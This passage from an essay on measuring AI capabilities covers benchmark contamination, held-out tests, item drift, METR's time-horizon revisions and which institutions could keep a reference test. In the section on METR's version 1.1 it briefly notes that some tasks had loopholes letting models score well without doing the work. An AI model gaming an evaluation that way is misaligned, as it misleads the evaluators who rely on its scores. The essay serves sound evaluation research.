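Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the benefit by disguising the code. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each fault, while checking that the fault remained. They tested Gemini only on the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of leaks.

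| Model | Original | Disguised | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 problems) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Rewording the descriptions made almost no difference, but the new names alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The disguise might have made the problems harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. That model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but the evidence is weak because a loss in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five problems.

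The disguise removes both memory of particular repairs and familiarity with a project's names, so the lost points are not all due to cheating. Someone who has worked for years on Django, one of the 12 projects, also finds faults faster because the names are familiar, and that knowledge is useful in real work.

Memory seems to matter most on the hardest problems. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the cases it judged contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten entries on the leaderboard. Their scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 75% to about 66%. On problems that would take a person one to four hours, every entry's score fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter ones. Contamination therefore most affects the problems that evaluators need to tell the best models apart.

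On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It argued that improvements no longer reflected real gains in software development and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This argument is convincing for differences of a few points near the top but less so for large differences, because DeepSeek-v4-Flash still led GPT-5.1 by about 30 points after Chen and colleagues disguised the code. Epoch AI still publishes results for the benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

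OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks built in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A new audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct repairs, while others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026), less than five months after making it.

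### Keeping the items secret

A held-out test is the obvious defence against leaks. For example, the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and stated that Anthropic had trained only on the separate public training set. In fact, the training data had included puzzles from both sets. Anthropic corrected the statement, and was able to replace the scores with clean results only because there was also a "semi-private" set that it had not trained on.

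Keeping a test secret does not prevent every problem. In the MuSR experiment, the half of the puzzles without near copies was in effect a held-out test, and scores on it still rose by 10 points or more. A hidden test can also become too easy, and models may recognise it from its form. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, too few to settle the question.

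Outsiders also have to trust that a secret test is sound. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its problems and tests. But when CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench, its private test of translating programs between languages. Readers could not check whether PortBench rejected correct solutions.

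Running the test also exposes it. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, an evaluator has to send the items there. The evaluator can keep the answer key, but the developer could work out the answers from the questions. A contract can forbid this, though the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the developer has complied. An evaluator can avoid the problem with an open model by running it on hardware it controls, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, so DeepSeek did not receive the items. The weights of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are not public, so CAISI presumably sent the items to outside servers. CAISI's other held-out test was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI explains that "semi-private" means a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks.

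### DeepSeek's published results and CAISI's

DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's suite. On the two held-out tests, it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points (ARC-AGI-2) and 16 points (PortBench). On six of the other seven tests, it ranged from five points behind to five points ahead, and averaged slightly less than one point ahead.

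We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had learned the public tests, but CAISI's results also contain evidence for another explanation. DeepSeek trailed Opus by 14 points on the seventh test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of cybersecurity challenges. CAISI drew these challenges from an existing university platform and does not list the test as held out. However, DeepSeek had not reported results on this test, and it had also not reported results on the two held-out tests.

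DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. If a developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten on which its model compares best, the model will look stronger than it is, even if no test item has leaked. The developer may also have trained the model mainly for the skills that those ten test. CAISI did not choose its benchmarks by their results, but DeepSeek may be weaker at some of the skills they test, such as abstract puzzles, cybersecurity and translating programs. Saturation could also hide some of the gap, since both models scored at least 90% on four of the six tests where they were close.

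Comparing the models on public and held-out items of the same kind would help separate these explanations. If DeepSeek trailed Opus by much more on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles than on equally difficult public ones, the selection of benchmarks could not explain the larger gap.

### The sealed test and the walled-in yard

The copy of the yard in the wall at Westminster was also hard to inspect, but the wall was there to protect the bar from damage, not to keep its length secret. Officials could have compared it with a thousand other bars every year without changing the length of any of them. A sealed test is more like the ampoules of hormone that laboratories use up, because it loses some of its value each time an evaluator sends it to a company's servers. Evaluators can make the test last longer by using only some of the items each time, but the results are then less certain. Using a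 random quarter of the items would roughly double the standard error from the choice of items.

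## How can a change in the test be told from a change in the models?

A new model that scores higher on a benchmark than last year's models did may be more capable. But the items may also have become easier for it, perhaps because they leaked, or the evaluator may have changed the software, the token budget or the grader. In logits, the three effects add up:

change in score = progress + item drift + effect of the setup

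Item drift is a change over time in how hard an item is for test-takers of the same ability. A series of scores gives an evaluator only the total on the left. Any split of that total among the three terms fits the scores equally well, and repeating the runs makes the total more precise but does not reveal the split. To separate the terms, the evaluator needs comparisons in which at least one term must be zero.

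### Keeping some models and items fixed

Frozen reference models can be used to detect a change in the test, because they can't improve or learn answers that leak after their training. If their scores on the same items differ from last year's by more than chance would explain, the setup has changed. Several reference models are better than one. When Sheepshanks suspected in 1855 that Bronze 28 had shrunk, he remeasured it against 27 other bars, since a disagreement with a single bar could have come from a change in that bar.

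The evaluator also keeps some items unchanged from one edition to the next, as anchors, and adds fresh items that no developer has seen. The reference models and the new models attempt both sets under the same setup. The evaluator uses the reference models' answers to place the fresh items on the old scale, and can then check whether the new models are equally far ahead of the reference models on both sets. The evaluator then drops any anchors whose difficulty has shifted and keeps some of the fresh items as anchors for the next edition.

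The table shows the pattern each kind of change would leave. "Lead" is the difference in logits between the new models and the reference models when the evaluator runs both today.

| What has changed | Reference models' score on old items | New models' lead on old items | New models' lead on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new models are more capable | Same | Larger | Larger |
| The old items have leaked | Same | Larger | Same |
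| The setup has become easier for every model | Higher | Same | Same |
| The setup has come to suit the new models in particular | Same | Larger | Larger |

Greater ability produces the same pattern as a setup that happens to suit the new models, for example because only they can use its tools. The evaluator can tell the two apart by also running the new models under the old setup.

The reference models must not have seen the anchors either. If they had, the leak would raise their scores too, and the new models' lead would not reveal it. Models whose training ended before anyone published the anchors are the safest choice. After a few years, though, they may be too weak to solve enough of the fresh items to place them on the scale.

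### A worked example

Suppose that the reference models score 60% on both the old items and the fresh ones, while the new models score 80% on the old items and 68% on the fresh ones. The new models' leads are:

Old items: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 logits

Fresh items: ln(0.68/0.32) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.75 − 0.41 ≈ 0.35 logits

If the fresh items measure the real progress, the new models should have scored 68% on the old items too, and item drift accounts for the other 12 points of their 80%. Models that had memorised three-eighths of the old items and scored 68% on the rest would reach that total, since 0.625 × 68% + 0.375 × 100% = 80%.

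Now add that the reference models had scored only 57% on the old items a year earlier, with the software of that time. Their rise to 60% is worth 0.12 logits and, chance aside, must come from the setup. Someone who compared last year's 57% with the new models' 80% would see a gain of 1.10 logits, of which less than a third is progress:

1.10 = 0.35 (progress) + 0.63 (item drift) + 0.12 (setup)

If we treat the four scores as independent, the difference of 0.63 logits has a standard error of about 0.44 with 100 items in each set, so chance could easily explain it. With 400 items in each set, the standard error falls to 0.22, and the difference is nearly three times the standard error.

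Even a difference too large for chance would suggest, but not prove, that the models had been exposed to the old items. Success might rise less steeply with ability on the fresh items, though the rise would have to be only about a third as steep as on the old items to explain the whole difference. The two sets might also require different skills, and developers might have worked hard on the skills in the old set without ever seeing its items. If the evaluator kept fresh items partly because a new model had failed them in a trial, that selection would bias the fresh set against new models.

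Faulty items alone could produce most of the difference. If a quarter of the fresh items had wrong answer keys and no model could pass them, the reference models would be solving 80% of the sound items and the new models about 91%. The new models' lead would then be 0.89 logits, close to their lead of 0.98 on the old items, which the evaluator has had longer to correct.

Equal leads on old and fresh items would not rule out exposure either. Training on near copies of some MuSR puzzles also raised models' scores on the benchmark's other puzzles, so fresh items written the same way could become easier along with the old ones.

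METR encountered this ambiguity when it recalculated models' time horizons (the length of task they complete half the time) without the roughly 15% of its software tasks that are public. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Although the drop looks like exposure, METR suspects that a handful of tasks had a large influence on the result. It traced almost all of the drop to a few public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, against 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or more accurate. METR's explanation is probably right, but it rests partly on Anthropic's word, and fresh tasks of the same kind would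 be a better test.

### Dropping anchors that have moved

Psychometricians have routine methods for finding bad anchors. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe two filters for the Duolingo English Test, a language exam whose questions change constantly, in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They first discard any anchor whose estimates had not settled by the end of the calculation. They then fit a provisional link between two periods, remove the 10% of anchors furthest from it, and refit the link, for up to five rounds. If all five rounds each remove 10% of the remaining anchors, 59% of those that passed the first filter survive.

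The formula for the final link limits the influence of any surviving anchor that disagrees with the rest. It also gives more weight to anchors with more responses, because their difficulties are better known.

Filters like these find the anchors that differ from the majority, which may not be the ones that leaked. If seven of ten anchors have leaked, and the new models lead by 1.25 logits on each of those and by 0.35 on each of the three sound ones, their average lead is 0.98. The sound anchors are 0.63 below that average, while the leaked ones are only 0.27 above it. An evaluator who removed the anchors furthest from the average would therefore remove the three sound ones and keep the seven leaked ones, which agree perfectly with each other.

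Rerunning the reference models would not expose the mistake, because a leak after their training does not affect them. The evaluator has to compare the anchors with fresh items before screening the anchors. Keeping a list of the dropped anchors, with a reason for each, also helps, because people who discard enough items can make almost any statistical model fit, as Michell complained of psychological tests.

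### METR's new tasks and new software

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks and left the remaining 102 unchanged. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. At the same time, METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

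METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under version 1.0. Its announcement gives old and new figures for seven of them.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
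| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both columns list the same models, so none of the changes is progress. But the trend now looks faster, because the estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations.

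Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. As METR points out for the trend, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and the two versions share many tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new set better and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated", which metrologists call the measurand.

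To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both programs. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the tasks fixed, any difference in a model's horizon comes from the software or from chance. Changing the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. The two effects therefore don't combine into a single correction, perhaps because of noise between runs.

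When METR compared results task by task on the old set, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, while the three other models tested showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes between versions, and that the tasks and random variation explain most of them. The results on the new tasks support this conclusion. The extra runs were needed to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

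### A correction to the calculation

A horizon can also change when the tasks, the software and the models' answers stay the same. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the program that fits each model's success curve. The program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

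This kind of mistake is the easiest to repair, because an evaluator who has kept the original results can recalculate all of them without running anything again, including those of models that no longer exist.

Other choices in the calculation remain open, and they matter most for the models nearest the limit of the test. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Without a few failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, which put its halfway point at a shorter task. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

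An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times for the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

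### Costa's audit of the link

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether one conversion factor could link versions 1.0 and 1.1. He plotted the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones for seven shared models and fitted a straight line. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same number, the slope would have been 1, but it was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

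If the slope is 1.206, two models whose horizons differ tenfold on version 1.0 differ by a factor of 10^1.206, or about 16, on version 1.1. The interval for that factor is 10.5 to 25. With such a slope, no single correction would convert old results into new ones.

The slope also affects the apparent pace of progress. Fitting the same line to the seven pairs in METR's January table gives a slope of about 1.26. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 131 days (165/1.26), which is exactly the change METR reported. The match is partly luck, because METR's two trends used somewhat different sets of models, but it suggests the change of scale could explain all of the apparent acceleration. Costa's lower slope may reflect the March correction, since his evidence runs to August.

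However, the slope depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the January figures give a slope of about 1.03, and the new version of the test looks like a nearly uniform increase of roughly 23%. With only five models left, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, which is too wide to show whether the increase is uniform. Costa left out one model at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but never left out both versions of GPT-4 together.

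Another reason to be wary of the GPT-4 figures is that, for horizons between about 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's performance can produce a large change in its horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Within this range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in this range, so the drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 might reflect only a few more failures.

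Costa estimates that seven models give about an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 0.25. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, an evaluator would need about 31 shared models for METR's test and about 23 for a link between MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both estimates assume that the extra models would be as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. An evaluator who chose models to cover the whole range of old scores might need fewer.

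Whether a link is a simple shift can depend on the scale. For the six models that Costa compared on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.976 in logits, 1.312 in percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the percentages. The logit result looks like a simple shift, but its interval is wide, from 0.793 to 1.159. The two tests also differ in content and answer options, so a slope near 1 would not show that they measure the same thing.

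### The harder tasks of November 2026

Version 1.1 soon ran short of difficult tasks too. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially.

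A doubling time based on the new tasks would be hard to compare with the earlier ones. Version 1.1 gave 131 days for models released since 2023, but 89 days for models released since 2024. A new figure of 110 days would look like an acceleration compared with 131 days, but a slowdown compared with 89. An evaluator would compare the rates fairly by fitting them to the same models over the same dates, on both the old tasks and the new.

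METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an evaluator added such tasks to an old benchmark and reported a single average, the score would fall even though the models had not changed. Reporting scores on the new kind of task separately avoids this.

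### Item banks that change all the time

Some testing organisations add and remove items continuously instead of moving from one edition to another. Reanalysing all their responses whenever the item bank changes would take more computation as responses accumulate, so Jewsbury and colleagues analyse each period separately and then combine the results.

The researchers tried the method on four quarters of data from the Duolingo test, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. One quarter defined the scale, and they converted each of the others to it using the items the two quarters shared. They repeated each conversion 200 times with slightly different but plausible values for the items, so the spread of the results includes the uncertainty of the conversion.

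The analysis of each quarter starts with the same prediction of every item's difficulty from its features, so simply combining the four results would count that prediction four times. A prediction with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 logits would then appear to have an uncertainty of 0.25. To correct this, Jewsbury and colleagues remove the prediction from all four results and add it back once. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data, and the stated uncertainties correlated at 0.97.

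This is good evidence that the shortcut reproduces the full analysis, but it can't show that the full analysis is right, because both assume that the anchors' overall difficulty has not changed. That assumption seems reasonable for a bank of tens of thousands of questions and a changing population of language learners. It is riskier for AI benchmarks, which may have a few dozen models, several of them trained by the same developer on much the same text.

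Companies that test their own AI products may rerun one benchmark many times a week while the product changes. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports on 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark for an agent that answers questions about data. The researchers estimated the questions' difficulties from the first 28 days and held them fixed for the next 24. With 200 questions, the best method chose each question based on earlier answers and came within 1.03 percentage points of the full score on average. A fixed set of 200 questions, spread across the range of difficulty, came within 1.40 points, and a random set within 1.79. The company used fixed sets because they were simpler to run.

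Evaluators could use the same methods to rerun reference models more cheaply. But She and Lin judged each method by how well it predicted the score on the full benchmark. If a leak made every question easier for the agent, scores on the short and full tests would rise together, and the short test would still look accurate by that measure.

They also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed. This was less accurate than running a random selection of about the same size. It is also a poor way to look for drift, because it assumes that those questions have not changed for the agent.

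### When the reference models disappear

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It says that some of the rest were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the agent software, and some had been far behind the leading models when they came out. Companies withdrew two others, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, before METR finished moving to Inspect. METR ran both on the new tasks, but only with the old software. The first is apparently the GPT-4 (0314) in the table of seven, so one of the two points with the most influence on the slope involved no change of software.

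A link with 31 shared models would have needed nearly every model that METR had measured with version 1.0. METR says that evaluating one model involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. At that rate, testing 31 models one after another would take about 7 to 14 months.

Evaluators can prepare for each model's retirement by running it on the new test beforehand. The new test must be ready in time, and the model's company chooses the retirement date.

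Open models avoid this problem, and Costa recommends that evaluators repeatedly test a "sentinel panel" of them. His record contains 35 open models, but none has a METR horizon. METR's log lists measurements of several, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, all made before the change to version 1.1.

Keeping a model's weights is not always enough to retest it, however. GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019, but METR did not rerun the model on the new tasks because doing so would have required significant changes to the software through which models use tools.

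## Who could declare a reference test authoritative?

Measuring how standards differ and declaring one of them the reference are separate acts. To compare the yards in 1743, Graham needed only good instruments and permission to visit, but making one bar the legal yard required the Act of 1824. A statute is not always necessary, since national laboratories adopted the yard of 1959 by agreement. Such an agreement binds only those who join it, so it is more useful to laboratories that want comparable results than to a government that wants to restrict models above a certain score.

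### How metrology institutes recognise one another

Metrologists now rely on both kinds of authority. An international conference defines the units, national laws determine where people must use them, and national metrology institutes check one another's standards. The first conference met in 1889. Salzenstein and colleagues describe how the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) compared each country's copies of the metre bar and the kilogram with the international prototypes and reported the differences.

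Since 1999 a mutual recognition arrangement has linked these comparisons to trade. In a key comparison, one institute, the pilot, writes the protocol and checks that a travelling standard (an object such as a gauge block) is stable. It sends the standard round the other institutes to measure, and remeasures it regularly to catch any drift. The pilot calculates a reference value from all the valid results, and each institute's difference from that value. After the participants and an international committee approve the report, it goes into a public database. Institutes that also pass a peer review can list their measuring capabilities there, and the signatories accept one another's calibration certificates.

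Institutes can compare their standards without first assuming that one of them is correct, as the Royal Society assumed the Exchequer rod was. Such a comparison can show that even the BIPM's standards differ from the consensus. In one reported in 2020, the institutes' combined value for the kilogram differed by 0.0188 milligrams, or about 19 parts in a billion, from the unit kept by the BIPM's working standards. A second comparison in 2021 and 2022 found a difference of 0.0152 milligrams. The standard uncertainty was about 0.0075 milligrams each time, so the two results agree.

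Industrial calibration laboratories get their standards from the national institutes and work under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory's staff, methods and equipment are adequate for the measurements it offers. The laboratory must also monitor the validity of its results, for example by comparing them with those of other laboratories. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a test properly, but not that the test measures anything useful, so an accredited AI evaluator could still run a badly designed benchmark.

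### Who tests AI models, and with what powers

The closest thing to an official AI test comes from the US government. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

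The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a company might doubt that cooperation is entirely voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September.

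Secrecy protects the test items, but it also stops outsiders from comparing the test with others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The Exchequer similarly both kept the standard yard and sealed the copies. It sealed the Clockmakers' yard in 1671, and the Royal Society published that yard's error only 72 years later.

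CAISI is in a weaker position than when it published its evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator who had tied other results to CAISI's common scale would now struggle to learn whether the scale had changed.

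The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times as much money but cannot compel companies to share their models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. That lack mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The British government has since proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith's commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

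In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In an attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was less certain than the other models' ratings because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

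The institutes published one joint set of results. In a key comparison, each would have measured the model separately, so the joint results can't show how closely they would have agreed. Their scale also needs a more exact definition to serve as a reference. The July report describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, but CAISI's May report said that 200 points triple the odds, which would make 400 points a ninefold increase. One figure is probably rounded.

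The international network, NAAIMES, has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. China, where Kimi K3 and DeepSeek were made, is not a member. The network's first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), helps outside evaluators choose and run existing benchmarks. It recommends always scoring responses the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It does not cover building new tests, testing agents or interpreting results. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

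A national metrology institute is one candidate to keep a reference test. Britain's institute, the National Physical Laboratory, says in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that it could offer standard datasets, testing methods and independence from companies, among other things. But it considers continually assessing whether AI algorithms meet requirements to be probably outside such institutes' remit. It also acknowledges that thorough work is slow and that large technology companies have far more money and staff. NIST is better placed in one respect because it is both the American metrology institute and CAISI's parent. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the institute's new AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

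METR, Epoch AI and MLCommons have no official mandate, but people already use their work as a reference. For example, Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons to give their own capability scale a practical meaning. Private groups can correct a faulty test without waiting for a legislature, though nobody is obliged to accept the correction.

Accreditation could make outside evaluators more trustworthy, but it would not settle which test they should use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for evaluators and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on testers that companies select.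 That is too strong, because CAISI chose its own tests for DeepSeek, but it fairly describes much of the market.

### Metrology in the EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission must also work with organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities" to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

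Article 15 creates a duty to encourage benchmarks, but it does not give anyone the power to declare one of them the reference, or say which organisations count as benchmarking authorities. On accuracy, it requires only that high-risk systems reach an appropriate level and that providers declare it, although *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reads the Act as requiring benchmarking for these systems. Two companies could therefore both declare 95% accuracy after using different test items and different metrics. The old Acts of Parliament had the same weakness, because they described the yard only as 36 inches.

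Recital 74 of the AI Act, which explains the purpose of this provision, refers to EU laws on weighing and measuring instruments. An inspector can check a shop's scales with a certified weight, but the Act provides no equivalent for checking an AI system's accuracy. Under the recital, the European Commission should also collaborate with international partners working on metrology for AI.

The work so far has concentrated on methods. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (April 2026) described prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness that European standards bodies were then drafting. The standard is expected to cover how to choose, measure and validate accuracy metrics. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reviewed the weaknesses of benchmarks and possible policy responses in *AI benchmarking* (2025), and the Commission says the centre is looking into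 benchmarking methods. There is still time to develop a reference, since Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

### One official test

A single official reference would greatly reduce the work of linking tests. Evaluators would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links to compare every pair among 20 tests directly, but 19 links would connect all the tests to one of them. If each link had an independent standard uncertainty of 0.1 logits, a comparison between two tests through the reference would have an uncertainty of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 logits. That increase seems small given the number of links saved. Results would also stay comparable over time if the reference's keepers linked each edition to the next.

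Governments have another reason to want an official test. A law that applies to models above a certain level of capability is hard to enforce until somebody specifies the test, the edition and the evaluation setup.

But the choice of benchmarks can change which AI model comes first, whereas the gaps between the yards were the same whichever one the Royal Society took as true. Developers would therefore have good reason to lobby over which benchmarks are chosen. Whoever sets an official safety test would also have to decide whether refusing more requests is safer, which no measuring laboratory can settle.

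Developers would also concentrate on the official test. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that benchmarks already influence what people build, because the winners gain recognition, downloads and trust. The incentive would be stronger if a score decided whether a company could sell its model. Keeping the test items secret would help, but developers could still train for the skills they expected the test to cover. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that if regulators rely on a saturated or contaminated benchmark, a system could win approval even though its capabilities and risks differ from what its score implies.

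Legislation moves slowly too. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the Joint Research Centre (2025) notes, 1,218 days before Article 15 first applies. If METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days held throughout, time horizons would grow over that period by a factor of:

2^(1218/131) ≈ 630

The trend may well change, but a test chosen to suit the best models at the start would probably be far too easy by the end. Legislators could avoid this by naming an institution and letting it issue new editions, much as international conferences have redefined the metre. The test's authority would then depend on the institution keeping its funding and independence. CAISI's recent troubles suggest that this is hard to guarantee.

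### Several references with published differences

Each institute could instead maintain its own reference test and regularly compare it with the others. The institutes would keep their test items secret but run the same frozen open models on every test to put the results on one scale. These models would serve as the travelling standard. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets.

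Take three such tests and two new models, with these invented abilities in logits:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

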